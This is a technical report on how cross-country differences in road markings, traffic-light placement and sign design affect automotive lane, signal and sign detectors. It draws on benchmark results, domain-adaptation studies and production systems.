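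In Japan, the Californian system would predict oncoming traffic on the wrong side of the car. Traffic there keeps left, so the lane beyond a yellow line on the car's left carries traffic in the same direction, and oncoming traffic is on the right. Adding Japan's left-hand driving rule to the system would remove that error but would not by itself enable it to recognize the lane-change ban.

As with the "50" disc, whether the camera model itself has made an error depends on its labels. The output "solid yellow line" is right in all three places, but "boundary with oncoming traffic" is wrong in Japan and at some German roadworks.

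### How developers train and score lane detectors

People label training images by clicking points along each line. The detector learns to reproduce those points, or to assign each pixel to a line or to the background. A common set-up has four line classes, based on each line's position from left to right across the road. These classes don't distinguish yellow lines from white or solid lines from broken.

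Two of the most widely used benchmarks are TuSimple, recorded on American highways, and CULane, recorded in Beijing. *Data Augmentation Strategies for Robust Lane Marking Detection* (2025) describes TuSimple as 6,408 highway frames in stable light and CULane as 133,235 frames from nine kinds of scene, including city streets.

Li, Zhang and colleagues give both scoring formulas in *Multi-level Domain Adaptation for Lane Detection* (2022). TuSimple's accuracy is the number of correct points divided by the number of points the test asks for:

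accuracy = Σ C / Σ S

C is the number of correct points in an image, and S is the number requested. A point normally counts as correct if it is within about 20 pixels of the labelled position, with a wider tolerance for slanted lines. A line counts as found if at least 85% of its points are correct. Suppose an image has four lines with 50 points each, and the detector gets every point right on three lines and 40 points right on the fourth. Its accuracy is 190/200, or 95%, but the fourth line counts as missed because only 80% of its points are correct.

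CULane uses the F1 score. The scoring program draws each predicted and labelled line as a band 30 pixels wide and counts a match if their IoU is above 0.5. For straight, parallel bands whose centers are d pixels apart, the IoU is (30 − d)/(30 + d), so a prediction can be up to about 10 pixels off and still match. A stricter version requires an IoU of 0.75, which allows about 4 pixels.

Neither score takes account of a line's colour or meaning. Suppose a Californian detector is tested on 1,000 lines on Japanese roads, 150 of which are yellow lines that ban lane changes. It finds 900 lines, including 135 of the yellow ones, and draws no false lines, so its F1 score is 0.95. If it labels every yellow line it finds "oncoming traffic beyond", only 765 of the 1,000 lines have both the right position and the right meaning, but the F1 score is still 0.95.

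### From TuSimple to CULane and back

Li and colleagues trained a detector on TuSimple and tested it on CULane, then compared it with the same network trained on CULane. The table gives F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column gives the difference between the two scores as a share of the locally trained network's score.

| CULane scenes | Trained on TuSimple | Trained on CULane | Share lost |
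|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50.0 | 91.9 | 46% |
| Curve | 34.2 | 69.7 | 51% |
| Arrow | 36.0 | 87.3 | 59% |
| No line | 18.5 | 46.6 | 60% |
| Dazzling light | 25.4 | 65.6 | 61% |
| Crowded | 25.5 | 71.0 | 64% |
| Night | 19.6 | 69.1 | 72% |
| Shadow | 16.8 | 74.2 | 77% |
| All scenes | 30.5 | 73.8 | 59% |

In the other direction, a detector trained on CULane was 60.9% accurate on TuSimple, compared with 95.6% for one trained on TuSimple. It missed 55% of the labelled lines, compared with 4%. The two directions are scored differently, so the figures don't show which is harder.

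China and the United States both use yellow lines between opposing flows and white lines between lanes in the same direction, so the yellow-and-white rule cannot explain this loss. Even if the rules had differed, misunderstanding a line's colour would not have been scored as an error. An unfamiliar colour could have lowered the scores only by making a line harder to find.

The pattern across scenes suggests causes other than marking design. Chinese markings have the same design by day and by night, yet the share lost rises from 46% in normal scenes to 72% at night and 77% in shadow, two conditions that are rare in TuSimple. In the "no line" scenes, where roads have little or no visible paint and the detector has to infer the lanes from other cues, the loss is 60%, almost the same as overall. A loss of this size can therefore arise even when there is hardly any paint that could differ between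 countries.

CULane also has more training data, with 88,880 training frames, about 14 times as many as TuSimple's whole set of labelled frames. A detector trained on TuSimple would probably do worse on varied streets even within one country.

Image shape may have contributed too. Li and colleagues resized every image to 768 by 256 pixels. TuSimple's originals measure 1280 by 720 and CULane's 1640 by 590, so resizing flattens TuSimple's images much more. A line at 45 degrees in both originals becomes about 31 degrees in the TuSimple input and 43 degrees in the CULane input. These angles assume the researchers didn't crop the images first, and their paper mentions no cropping. Differences between the cameras and their mountings would add further variation, as with sign datasets.

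Marking design could still explain part of the loss. American dashes are about half as long as those on fast Chinese roads, and city streets have arrows and crossings that highways lack. The test cannot measure how much these differences matter.

### Adaptation with unlabelled images

Li and colleagues then tried to recover the lost accuracy with unlabelled images from the target dataset. Their method, MLDA, continues to train on labelled source images and adds three steps.

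1. The detector labels the target images itself, and the method keeps only pixels that pass a confidence threshold. Since most of an image is background, a single threshold would leave few line pixels to learn from. MLDA therefore accepts line pixels above 0.3 but background pixels only above 0.8.
2. The method pushes the features of detected lane lines away from those of other straight edges on the road. It first extends broken detections into neighbouring pixels, which reduces gaps in the lines.
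3. A further part of the network predicts which of the four lines are present. This uses the lines' usual positions to correct confusion between them.

The second step uses a triplet loss. For two detected lane lines a and p, and another edge n, the network minimises

max{0, ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + 1}

where f gives the features. If the squared distance is 0.4 between the two lane lines and 1.2 between a line and the other edge, the loss is 0.2. It reaches zero once the other edge is at least 1 unit further away than the second lane line.

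This step may be risky where markings are unfamiliar. The method collects its "other edges" from straight lines inside the driving area that the detector did not recognise as lane lines. If the detector missed a yellow roadworks line, the method could train the network to treat the only valid lane line as background. Li and colleagues did not test this case.

| CULane to TuSimple | Accuracy | Drawn lines that were wrong | Labelled lines missed |
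|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 60.9% | 31.6% | 55.2% |
| Maximum Squares | 76.0% | 38.2% | 42.8% |
| ADVENT | 77.1% | 39.7% | 43.9% |
| PyCDA | 80.9% | 51.9% | 45.1% |
| MLDA, step 1 only | 84.6% | 40.7% | 34.8% |
| MLDA, steps 1 and 2 | 86.9% | 29.7% | 25.0% |
| MLDA, all steps | 89.7% | 29.5% | 18.4% |
| Trained on TuSimple | 95.6% | 19.3% | 4.1% |

MLDA closed 83% of the accuracy gap in this direction. TuSimple's accuracy measure doesn't penalise extra lines, so PyCDA, an earlier method, raised accuracy by 20 points even though more than half the lines it drew were wrong.

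From TuSimple to CULane, MLDA raised the F1 score from 30.5 to 38.4, which closed only 18% of the gap. Of the three earlier methods, one gained half a point and two lowered the score. MLDA also drew more false lines at crossroads (11,386, against 7,405 without adaptation). Li and colleagues report each method's best result on the target dataset. Selecting that result requires labels that a developer in a new country would not have, so the reported gains are probably somewhat optimistic.

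Adaptation seems to work well from varied city scenes to simple highways, but poorly in the other direction. As with signs, a detector cannot learn through adaptation that a marking means something different in another country.

### Other cross-dataset tests

More recent studies also report "cross-dataset" results, but they use the term for different kinds of test. *Structure-Enhanced Features and Quality-Aware Dynamic Anchor Scoring for Robust Lane Detection* (2026) describes lane-detector improvements that the researchers developed mainly on the video dataset VIL-100. On CULane, they raised one detector's F1 score from 78.95 to 79.09, and from 60.65 to 60.86 under the stricter threshold. Scores near 79 are normal for a detector trained on CULane and far above the 30.5 that Li and colleagues measured without local training, so the researchers probably retrained the detector on CULane. If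 so, the result shows that the method works on a second dataset but doesn't show whether a trained model would work in a new country.

*TwinMixing* (2026) comes closer to testing a move from America to Europe. The researchers trained a small network on BDD100K, a collection of American driving videos, and applied it to Cityscapes, which shows European cities, and to ACDC, which covers night, rain, fog and snow. They report strong generalisation, with lower accuracy in some scenes, but support this with example pictures instead of scores. The pictures can show that the network finds some European lines, but not how many it misses. Scores may be missing because neither Cityscapes nor ACDC labels lane lines separately from the road.

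*GLane3D* (2025) tests detectors that locate lane lines in three dimensions. The researchers trained them on OpenLane, which consists of real American images, and tested them on Apollo, whose images are computer-generated. They list camera position, surroundings and lane structures as differences between the two datasets. GLane3D transferred better than the earlier methods, but the test changed both the camera and the type of image, from real to artificial. Lines also count as correct in the F1 score if they are within 1.5 m of the labelled position, so large errors close to the car may not lower the score.

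The main change is in viewpoint in *Data Augmentation Strategies for Robust Lane Marking Detection*, one of several studies whose "target domain" is not a place. Its target images come from a camera pointed towards the car's wheels and the neighbouring line.

None of these tests isolates the effect of national marking style. Each either changes the camera, the scenery or the kind of image along with the markings, or has no score for transfer between countries.

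### Datasets with colour labels

Some datasets do label what a line looks like, and a few also label its purpose.

| Dataset | Country | Labels beyond position |
|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | United States | White or yellow, single or double, solid or dashed; kerbs and crossings |
| OpenLane | United States | 14 classes that combine colour and pattern, or mark a kerb |
| VPGNet | South Korea | 17 classes of lines and other markings |
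| ApolloScape | China | Colour, pattern and purpose, such as dividing lanes or stopping |

All three countries use yellow markings to separate opposing traffic. Training a model on one of these datasets and testing it on another could show whether it recognises the colours and patterns of markings in another country. The test would not cover the German or Japanese meaning of yellow, or the white centre line usual in Europe. The labels would also need matching, because a class such as "single yellow" gives less information than ApolloScape's labels, which combine colour and purpose.

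Norway and Sweden would make a better comparison. Norway has yellow centre lines and Sweden white ones, but the landscape, weather and vehicles are much alike. Researchers could drive one car with one camera through both countries, train a detector on the Swedish images and compare its scores on similar roads on either side of the border. The Zenseact Open Dataset already provides some of the data. It covers 14 European countries, including these two, labels lane markings and records the country of each image. The comparison would still have to account for other differences in the markings, such as dash length.

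Simulation allows tighter control. *Towards Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2023) describes CARLANE, a benchmark for adapting lane detectors from simulated to real images. For one part of the benchmark, the researchers matched the mix of left curves, right curves and straight roads in the simulated images to that in TuSimple, so that differences in road shape would not dominate the results. Researchers could similarly render one simulated road with American, German and Japanese markings, keeping the camera, light and traffic identical so that any change in the position score would come from the markings.

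To detect a changed meaning, the testers would also have to label what lies beyond each line and whether the car may cross it. They could then report, for each colour, how many correctly located lines also had the right meaning.

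## Traffic lights: near-side and far-side placement, and detector tests

American rules put the main traffic lights at least 12 m beyond the stop line, while German ones usually stand within a few metres of it. When a car is first in line at a red light, its camera has the lamps well within view in America, but in Germany they may be above or beside the picture. None of the tests described here measures how much this difference alone lowers a detector's accuracy, because each also changes the camera, the place or the list of classes. The largest drop occurred within one country, where a detector trained in Germany scored an mAP of 0.61 on its own dataset and 0.28 on new German images.

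### Where countries put their signals

In the United States, each approach to a junction needs at least two signal heads (housings with a set of lamps) for its main movement. Delaware's administrative code, which follows the MUTCD, requires the main head to be at least 40 feet (12 m) beyond the stop line. The distance may not exceed 180 feet (55 m) unless the road authority adds a near-side head. If the distance is between 150 and 180 feet, engineers judge whether adding a near-side head would help.

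The drawing in FHWA's *Lateral and Longitudinal Location of Primary Signal Faces* (2009) also limits how far to the side the main signal heads can be. They should be between two lines that start 10 feet (3 m) behind the stop line and spread 20 degrees to the left and right of the approach's centre. These figures come from the 2009 manual. FHWA's *11th Edition of the MUTCD* (2023) replaced it and was revised in December 2025, but many American traffic lights were installed under earlier editions.

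Far-side traffic lights are optional under the Vienna Convention, whereas they are the standard arrangement under the MUTCD. According to the Convention text in the United Nations' *Road Signs and Signals* (2006), signals at a junction must stand before it or hang above its middle. Authorities may repeat them on the far side, at the driver's eye level, or both.

| Country | Usual main head | Usual repeater |
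|---|---|---|
| Germany | Right of the road, close to the stop line | Overhead or on the left, also close to the stop line |
| France | Right of the road, close to the stop line | Small lamps at eye level on the same pole |
| Britain | Left kerb, just past the stop line | Far side of the junction |
| Japan | Far side, over the road | Near side, at many larger junctions |
| United States | Far side, often over the road | Near side, at wide junctions or on bends |

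Near-side signals encourage drivers to stop behind the line, because a driver who rolls past it can no longer see the light. This keeps the pedestrian crossing clear. Near-side placement also makes it obvious which junction the light belongs to. However, the first driver in the queue has to look up steeply, a problem France solves with small eye-level lamps.

Far-side signals are easy to see from the first car and remain visible to a driver waiting in the middle of the junction to turn. But at a wide junction the lamps look small, and drivers have less reason to stop exactly at the line. Britain gets some of the benefits of both layouts by repeating its near-side signal on the far side.

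### What the camera sees at the stop line

Suppose a camera sits 1.4 m above a flat road and 2 m behind the front bumper. It sees 20 degrees up and down, and its focal length is 1,200 pixels. A near-side head has 200 mm lenses, is 3 m high and stands 2 m past the stop line. A far-side head has 300 mm lenses, is 5.5 m high and stands 23 m past the line. For a head at height h and distance d from the camera, with lenses of width w,

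angle above the horizon = arctan((h − 1.4) / d)

width of the lens in pixels = 1,200 × w / d

When the car stops at the line, the near-side signal head is 4 m from the camera and 22 degrees up, outside the image. The far-side head is 25 m away and 9 degrees up, and its lens is about 14 pixels wide in the image.

| Car's distance from the line | Near-side angle | Near-side lens | Far-side angle | Far-side lens |
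|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 2° | 4 pixels | 3° | 5 pixels |
| 20 m | 4° | 10 pixels | 5° | 8 pixels |
| 0 m | 22° | Out of view | 9° | 14 pixels |

Near-side and far-side heads look much alike in size and position for most of the approach. A model that has learned where lights usually appear in one layout should therefore have little trouble with the other at 50 m, and should start to have difficulty only in the last few metres.

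The pole-mounted head in this example leaves the top of the picture only when the camera is 4.4 m away, so a driver who stopped a metre short would keep it in view. A head 5.5 m above the road at the same place disappears earlier, at 11 m, so Germany's overhead repeaters are little help to a camera like this. Heads can also leave the picture at the side, as a pole 3 m to the right does at about 5 m with a 61-degree horizontal view.

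American signal heads stay in view even at the shortest distance the rules allow. A head 5.5 m high and 12 m beyond the stop line would be 16 degrees up. A fairly narrow camera is also wide enough to capture them. The camera used for the American LISA traffic-light images has a horizontal view of about 43 degrees, according to *Traffic Light Recognition using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023). This gives about 21.5 degrees to each side, slightly more than the 20 degrees in FHWA's drawing.

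*The ATLAS of Traffic Lights* (Polley, Polley and colleagues, 2025) describes a research car in Karlsruhe, Germany, that uses three cameras because European city lights stand so close to the stop line. The main camera has a field of view of 61 by 39 degrees, almost the same vertically as in the example. Within 10 m of a junction, the car switches its second video stream from a telephoto camera to a wide-angle one with a field of view of 106 by 92 degrees.

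Traffic lights become recognisable at only about 50 m in the wide camera's images, compared with 130 m for the main camera and 200 m for the telephoto one. Models trained on existing public datasets also did much worse on wide-angle images, particularly with lights over the road, which the camera sees from a steep angle. A developer who adds a wide camera for Germany therefore also needs wide-angle training images.

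### Errors to expect from the other layout

The following errors are inferences from the geometry and the rules. The simplest is a missed light. American images contain few large signal heads near the top edge, so a detector trained on them may overlook a German one there even if the camera has captured it.

A more serious error is choosing another junction's light. Suppose a car with an American system waits at a German stop line and its own red light is out of view. The light at the next junction, 60 m ahead, is green. A system that looks for its signal on the far side could mistake that green light for its own.

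The two layouts also differ in where a driver sees the backs of the signals for oncoming traffic. In Germany they are on the far side of the junction, roughly where an American system would search for the signals that apply to its own car. In the United States they are on the near side. A detector that recognises housings by shape might report these backs as lights that are switched off.

A red light's position can also change where the driver must stop. Under the Convention, if there is no stop line, a driver must not pass the level of a near-side signal. If the signal is in the middle or on the far side, the driver must not enter the junction. Software written for near-side signals might stop the car at the pole, which is 23 m too far for the far-side head in the example.

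Differences in lens size can also cause errors in estimating distance. Polley and colleagues describe an earlier mapping method that assumes every light is the same size and estimates its distance from its size in the image. If such a method assumed American 300 mm lenses, a German head with 200 mm lenses and a proportionally smaller housing would appear 30 m away when it was 20 m away. The method combines several views of each light, which should reduce the error.

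### Which light governs the lane

*Robust Traffic Light Detection Using Salience-Sensitive Loss* (2023) calls a light salient if it is at the driver's own junction and controls the direction the driver is taking. A left-turn light is not salient to a driver outside the left-turn lane. The study presents the first dataset with such labels for American lights. It also gives salient lights extra weight in training, which helps the detector find them but does not teach it to distinguish them from other lights.

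The crudest rule is to pick the largest and highest light. Polley and colleagues tried this for the ATLAS study and found it failed in many cases, for instance by choosing an overhead light instead of a closer one for the car's own lane.

Polley, Pavlitska and colleagues (2024), in *TLD-READY*, used the arrows painted on the road. Their method has three steps:

1. A detector finds the arrows and labels their direction.
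2. A classifier made of small decision trees decides whether each arrow belongs to the car's lane. It uses the arrow's direction, its size and its position in the image.
3. A matching rule pairs the relevant arrows with lights for the same direction. If no light shows a right arrow, for example, a right arrow on the road goes with a plain round light.

If the arrows are out of sight, as they often are near the stop line, the system uses those it detected earlier. On the German DriveU images, the second step was right 96% of the time. On test drives with a different camera, the arrow detector still worked well, but the classifier's predictions were inadequate. The researchers thought it needed further training on new data. The classifier had probably learned where arrows appear in DriveU's 2048 by 1024 images, but the test car's images were 1920 by 1200. This is the clearest sign in these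 studies that learned positions can fail.

Matching by direction doesn't depend on where the lights stand, which should help in a country with a different layout. But it requires arrows that look familiar, and many ordinary lanes have no arrows.

*LightFormer* (2023) skips the separate assignment step. The model takes several video frames and outputs whether traffic in each direction may proceed, which required relabelling the Bosch and LISA images. A model trained this way on American roads would probably learn the local layout along with the colours, so a developer could not replace the assignment rule on its own.

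### Assignment with a map

A map that records where each light stands and which movement it controls removes most of the uncertainty about which light applies to the car. In *Video-based Traffic Light Recognition by Rockchip RV1126 for Autonomous Driving*, Fan, Kong and colleagues (2025) combine a video model with detailed maps to read the light for the car's own lane. The ATLAS system also uses such a map. It projects a ray from the camera through the centre of each detected light and measures how far the ray passes from each mapped light. It then matches detected lights to mapped ones so that the total distance is as small as possible, and accepts a match only if its distance is under 2 m.

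For example, suppose mapped light A hangs 2 m to the left of mapped light B, and an error in the car's estimated position shifts both rays 1.5 m to the left. The ray for A now passes 1.5 m from A and 3.5 m from B, and the ray for B passes 0.5 m from A and 1.5 m from B. Matching each ray to its nearest light would assign both to A. Minimising the total distance instead gives the correct pairing, which totals 3.0 m, compared with 4.0 m for the reverse.

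The system stores the last nine detections of each light and weights them by confidence and age. It halves a detection's weight if the detected arrow does not match the map. It groups lights that control the same movement and applies the most certain reading in the group to all of them.

In 230 minutes of automated driving in Karlsruhe, the safety driver never had to override the system's reading of a traffic light. Polley and colleagues checked the first ten minutes frame by frame and found that the system identified the state of lights within 120 m correctly 99.33% of the time. The errors came from delays in recognising a change, which averaged 184 milliseconds. The car drove in one mapped city with cameras chosen for that city's layout, so this result is weak evidence of how the system would perform in an unmapped country.

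A map also does not help if the light is outside the camera's view. In the ATLAS system, a detection loses all its weight after three seconds, and the driving software treats an unknown light as red. Without its wide camera, the car could wait at a German stop line and never detect the change to green.

### Lamps, arrows and flashes

Signals also differ in how they look and in what order they light up.

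| Signal | Where it is common | Change for a model trained elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal housing | Japan, Texas, Quebec | Changed appearance |
| Red with amber before green | Germany, Britain | New class |
| Flashing green | Austria, Russia, China; British Columbia | New class, and a different meaning in British Columbia |
| Flashing yellow arrow | United States | New class |
| Countdown in seconds | China, India, Türkiye | Changed appearance, or new class if the system must read it |
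| Green arrow beside a red light | Japan, parts of Europe | New combination |
| Black arrow on a red disc | Germany | Changed appearance |
| Bluish green lamp | Japan | Changed appearance |

The Convention allows horizontal housings, with red on the left where traffic keeps right, as in Texas, and on the right where traffic keeps left, as in Japan, which follows this pattern although it is not a party. A model that relied on the lamp positions used in one of these places would confuse red and green in the other. Colour normally distinguishes the lamps, but a bright lamp at night can appear almost white in the image, which makes position the better clue.

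Red with amber means that the signal is about to turn green, though drivers must still wait. An American detector with three colour classes has to classify it as either red or yellow. Red is correct for the whole phase, while yellow wrongly suggests that red comes next. It is also hard to collect images of the phase. In Germany it lasts about one second, so the ATLAS team, which labelled two images per second, would get about two per change. The team kept every image of the phase, even when the car was standing still.

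Flashing green is the clearest example of conflicting signal meanings. In Austria, Russia and China it warns that green is about to end, but in British Columbia it marks a pedestrian-operated signal and may continue for a long time. The 2006 text of the Convention lists no flashing green for vehicles.

A flashing red light also has two meanings. At an American junction it works like a stop sign, so drivers must stop and may then go on if the way is clear. Under the Convention it means drivers must not pass, and it may appear only at special sites such as level crossings and swing bridges.

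A single image cannot show that a light is flashing. *aUToLights* (2023) describes Michigan's flashing yellow arrow, which alternates between a lit arrow and a dark head, and adds a class for the dark phase. Smoothing over time does not necessarily solve the problem. The ATLAS system accepts a new state after only three to five detections, or about a tenth of a second. If a light is dark for half a second in each flash, the system's output would probably alternate between "yellow" and "off". A video model such as that of Fan and colleagues could learn the pattern if its frames cover at least one full flash.

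An unlit traffic signal can have different meanings. Germany has two-lamp signals without a green lamp that stay dark until someone needs them, and drivers may pass while they are off. In most US states, drivers must treat a junction signal that has lost power as an all-way stop. "Off" is the right label in both countries, but other software has to apply the local rule.

TLD-READY's label list allows only one colour and one symbol per head, so it cannot fully describe a Japanese head that shows a red disc with green arrows below it for the permitted directions. If the detector labels the whole head "red", the reading is wrong for a driver going straight ahead on a green arrow. Labelling each lit lamp separately would avoid this.

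German red arrow signals show a black arrow on a red disc, while American ones show a red arrow on a black background. From a distance, the German version looks much like a plain red light, so a model trained on American signals might apply it to every lane.

Japan's bluish green lights should be a minor problem for a network trained on varied images. They matter more for systems that identify colour by fixed thresholds, because thresholds set for one country's lamps could exclude another's. TLD-READY describes one such system, which finds lights with a neural network and then uses thresholds to determine their colour. It reached about 95% accuracy on a small dataset from Tongji University in China.

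### Traffic-light datasets

| Dataset | Recorded in | Images | Vehicle classes | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosch | San Francisco Bay Area | About 13,400 | 13 in training, 4 in the test | Day |
| LISA | San Diego | 43,007 | 7 | Day and night |
| DriveU | 11 German cities | About 40,000 | 20 | No rain |
| ATLAS | Germany | 33,044 | 25 | Includes 2,776 rain images |
| SJTU | China | 5,786 | 5 | Flicker and changes in exposure |

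Ertler and colleagues noted that there was little variety within older sign datasets, and the traffic-light datasets have similar limits. The two American ones, Bosch and LISA, differ enough to complicate any comparison. *LightFormer* describes the Bosch scenes as simple and the LISA scenes as much harder, with crowded junctions by day and street lamps that resemble signals by night. Sources also disagree about where LISA was recorded. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) gives San Diego, while the 2023 survey of traffic-light recognition names San Francisco, Berkeley and Chicago.

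*What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* also notes that LISA's labels omit some lights, including a red arrow. If a foreign detector found this arrow, the correct detection would count as a false alarm. The survey adds that Bosch's training and test images come from different places, and that the two sets differ in the number of lights per image.

Ulm University's *DriveU Traffic Light Dataset (DTLD)* has the most detailed labels. It labels more than 230,000 lights by direction, symbol and relevance to the car. These labels combine into 344 classes, which researchers usually merge or filter. Other datasets lack many of these details, so comparisons between countries can often use only red, yellow and green.

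The Chinese SJTU dataset has a class called "wait", according to *An Indian Roads Dataset for Supported and Suspended Traffic Lights Detection* (2022). The American and German lists have no such class. The TLD-READY researchers left the SJTU dataset out because it was small. None of the tests below transfers a detector between China and another country.

### Results within countries

For TLD-READY, Polley and colleagues trained detectors on four datasets and tested each detector on the dataset it was trained on. The results show how much scores vary for reasons other than transfer between countries, which the tests did not measure.

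| Dataset | Country | mAP of the detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Bosch | United States | 0.52–0.62 |
| LISA | United States | 0.59–0.65 |
| HDTLR, a private dataset from Karlsruhe | Germany | 0.85–0.99 |
| DriveU | Germany | 0.26–0.61 |

The two German datasets, DriveU and Karlsruhe, differ more from each other than DriveU does from the American datasets. The Karlsruhe images are easier because they show the lights close and large.

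The scores also depend heavily on which classes are included. On the Bosch test, one detector scored 0.90 for green, 0.84 for red and 0.76 for yellow, a mean of 0.83. Its mAP over all four classes was 0.62, 21 points lower, which means it scored about zero on the rare fourth class, lights that were off.

Most detectors scored up to 0.95 on validation images from the original Bosch and LISA training sets, but no more than 0.65 on the separate test images. A large drop can therefore occur even when the country, camera and lamp design stay the same.

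The researchers then tested a detector, already trained on DriveU, on ten drives through Karlsruhe. It almost always recognised the colours correctly, but it reported many lights where there were none and confused arrows at long range. On labelled images from these drives it scored 0.28. After further training on local images, it scored 0.959 on a drive from another season. The local training images came from the same car and city as that drive, so the detector may not score as high elsewhere.

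The ATLAS study repeated the comparison with newer detectors. The table gives mAP at an IoU of 0.50.

| Detector | DriveU training, DriveU test | DriveU training, ATLAS test | Both for training, DriveU test | Both for training, ATLAS test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8x | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| YOLOv9e | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| YOLOv10x | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| YOLO11x | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

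Detectors trained only on DriveU lost 9 to 11 points on ATLAS. New classes could explain most or all of this loss, since ATLAS has 25 classes and TLD-READY's version of DriveU has 20. If all 25 occur in the ATLAS test and YOLO11x scores zero on the five it never learned, its mean AP on the other 20 is 0.53 × 25/20 = 0.66, slightly above its 0.64 on DriveU. With AP averaged over the stricter IoU thresholds, the same calculation gives 0.43 on ATLAS, compared with 0.46 on DriveU, so a small loss remains.

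Polley and colleagues saw a severe drop in performance in rain and on wide-angle images. This drop may not show up in the average because most ATLAS images come from the medium camera and show no heavy rain.

The same type of detector, YOLOv8x trained on DriveU, scored 0.28 on the Karlsruhe drives and 0.53 on ATLAS, although the same research car recorded both sets. Correcting for missing classes in the same way would raise the lower score only to 0.35, so they cannot explain the gap. The choice of images evidently matters a great deal, so a cross-border drop of 20 or 30 points would be weak evidence about signal placement.

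### A test across borders

*Traffic Light Recognition Using Deep Learning and Prior Maps for Autonomous Cars* (2019) comes closest to testing a detector across countries. The researchers trained a detector on German images from DriveU and American images from LISA, then tested the complete system in Vitória, Brazil. They used only two classes, red and green, and kept only DriveU lights that faced the car, were switched on and had at least three lamps. A map indicated where the relevant lights were.

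According to the ATLAS study, the earlier system first read lights correctly at 84 m, its output switched rapidly between classes, and it sometimes mistook red for green. The ATLAS system first identified lights at 169.5 m on average, and its output did not flicker within 120 m. However, it had newer detectors, better cameras, smoothing over time and local training images, any of which could account for the difference.

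The Brazilian test also cannot isolate the effect of placement, because the detector's training data included both near-side and far-side signals. The map also helped with assignment, the step that placement should affect most. Measuring how much the move itself reduced accuracy would require a comparison with a detector trained on data from Vitória.

### How a test could isolate placement

Researchers could use British junctions to separate the effect of signal placement on detection from the effects of camera and lamp design. The near-side signal and its far-side repeater usually show the same colours with the same kind of lamps, and one camera can film both. Researchers could run a detector trained on American images on British ones and compare how many near-side and far-side heads it finds. They would need to compare heads of equal size in pixels, because the far-side ones are further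 away.

Suppose that, among heads 10 to 15 pixels wide, the American-trained detector finds 85% of those on the far side and 60% of those on the near side, a gap of 25 points. Near-side heads might be harder for any detector, for instance because trees hide them more often, so the researchers would also test a detector trained in Britain. If it finds 90% of the far-side heads and 85% of the near-side heads, then 5 of the 25 points reflect general difficulty, and about 20 come from the American training.

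This comparison would cover only signal heads inside the picture. Testers would need to measure the share outside it separately, because training cannot help a detector find a light the camera did not film. To test assignment, they would record how often the system chose the right light when only the near-side head, only the far-side head or both were visible. In a simulator, they could also move the same pole from one side of the junction to the other while keeping the lamps, camera and traffic the same.

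## How production cars handle sign differences between countries

A carmaker can fit a separate sign recogniser for each region, use one recogniser everywhere and give it the country as an input, or store the expected speed limits in a map. Most cars sold in Europe combine a camera with a map. In a British road test published in 2026, three production cars showed the right limit for 91% to 98% of the distance driven, but at only 74% to 90% of the points where the limit changed. The published results do not show how many of these errors were caused by national differences in signs.

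### Separate models for each region

NVIDIA sells chips and software for automated driving. According to its documentation for an older release, a network called DriveNet finds signs, and a second network, SignNet, classifies the cropped images. SignNet has separate models for three regions.

| Region | Model outputs | Distinct class labels |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 312 | 273 |
| European Union | 242 | 232 |
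| Japan | 184 | 151 |

The sample program loads an American model unless the user selects another. NVIDIA says the EU models "may be appropriate" in other countries that follow the Vienna Convention. That seems reasonable for Norway but less so for Chile, which uses yellow diamond-shaped warning signs. The company also recommends a camera set-up similar to the one that recorded its training images, so choosing the right regional model does not guarantee good results.

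Mapillary, which extracts map data from street photographs, took a similar approach in 2015. In *Traffic Sign Updates*, Yubin announced regional packages for Australia (75 classes), Brazil (82), Canada (86), Europe (79) and the United States (84). The European package included national variants of some signs because their designs differed within the region. By 2019 Mapillary's research dataset used a single worldwide list of classes, but its commercial service may still have used the regional packages.

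Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance cameras, offers a more recent system that determines the speed limit without a map. According to The Verge Today, an unofficial copy of a 2023 press report, the system is certified in the 27 EU countries and several others. A system certified this widely could use one model everywhere or switch between regional models without the driver noticing.

### Regional models or one global model

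A regional model has fewer classes to confuse. An American model cannot label a warning diamond "priority road" if it has no such class. A single model covering NVIDIA's three regions would need 656 classes, minus duplicates for shared signs such as the stop octagon. With separate models, engineers can also add a Japanese sign without retesting the American model.

A global model can avoid many of the same confusions if other software tells it the country. The software multiplies each class's score by a weight w that reflects how common the sign is there:

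p_k = w_k exp(z_k) / Σ_j w_j exp(z_j)

Suppose a blurred yellow diamond gets a logit of 4.0 for "priority road" and 3.6 for "American warning", with all other classes negligible. Without weights, the model chooses "priority road" with a probability of 60%. If the weight for "American warning" in the United States is 50 times the weight for "priority road", the model chooses "American warning" instead, with a probability of 97%.

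Weights are also safer than a strict filter if the system has the wrong country. Suppose a car in the United States has its country set to Germany, and the software gives "priority road" 50 times the weight. On a sharp image with logits of 1.0 for "priority road" and 8.0 for "American warning", the model still gives the correct class a probability of 96%. A filter that removed every class not used in Germany would rule out the correct class, as would loading a German model.

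The other argument for a global model is that it can learn from more photographs. A photograph of a faded red triangle in one Convention country may help the model recognise a similar sign in another, and Zhao, Qi and colleagues report about 90% accuracy on Turkish and American signs after training on a worldwide collection without images from the test region. The arguments for regional models are that a carmaker selling in a few large markets can collect local images, and that a smaller list of signs makes testing easier. NVIDIA and Mapillary gave no accuracy figures that would show which approach works better.

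Even a regional model needs country information, because signs such as the "50" disc and the EU's motorway signs can mean different things within a region. The choice between regional and global models therefore mainly affects training data, testing and maintenance.

### What a map adds

A map stores the speed limit for each stretch of road, and the car uses satellite positioning to find which stretch it is on. This helps where a limit applies without a sign or a lorry hides the sign, and it helps most on roads with few signs. *Quantifying the Foregone Benefits of Intelligent Speed Assist* (Peiris, 2022) describes a method for estimating how much safety benefit Australia loses because its road infrastructure does not suit speed assistance.

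TomTom's white paper *Speed Limit Maps* argues that safety ratings favour systems that use a map, alone or with a camera. TomTom sells maps, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but EU rules also describe the combination of camera, satellite positioning and digital map as the most reliable option.

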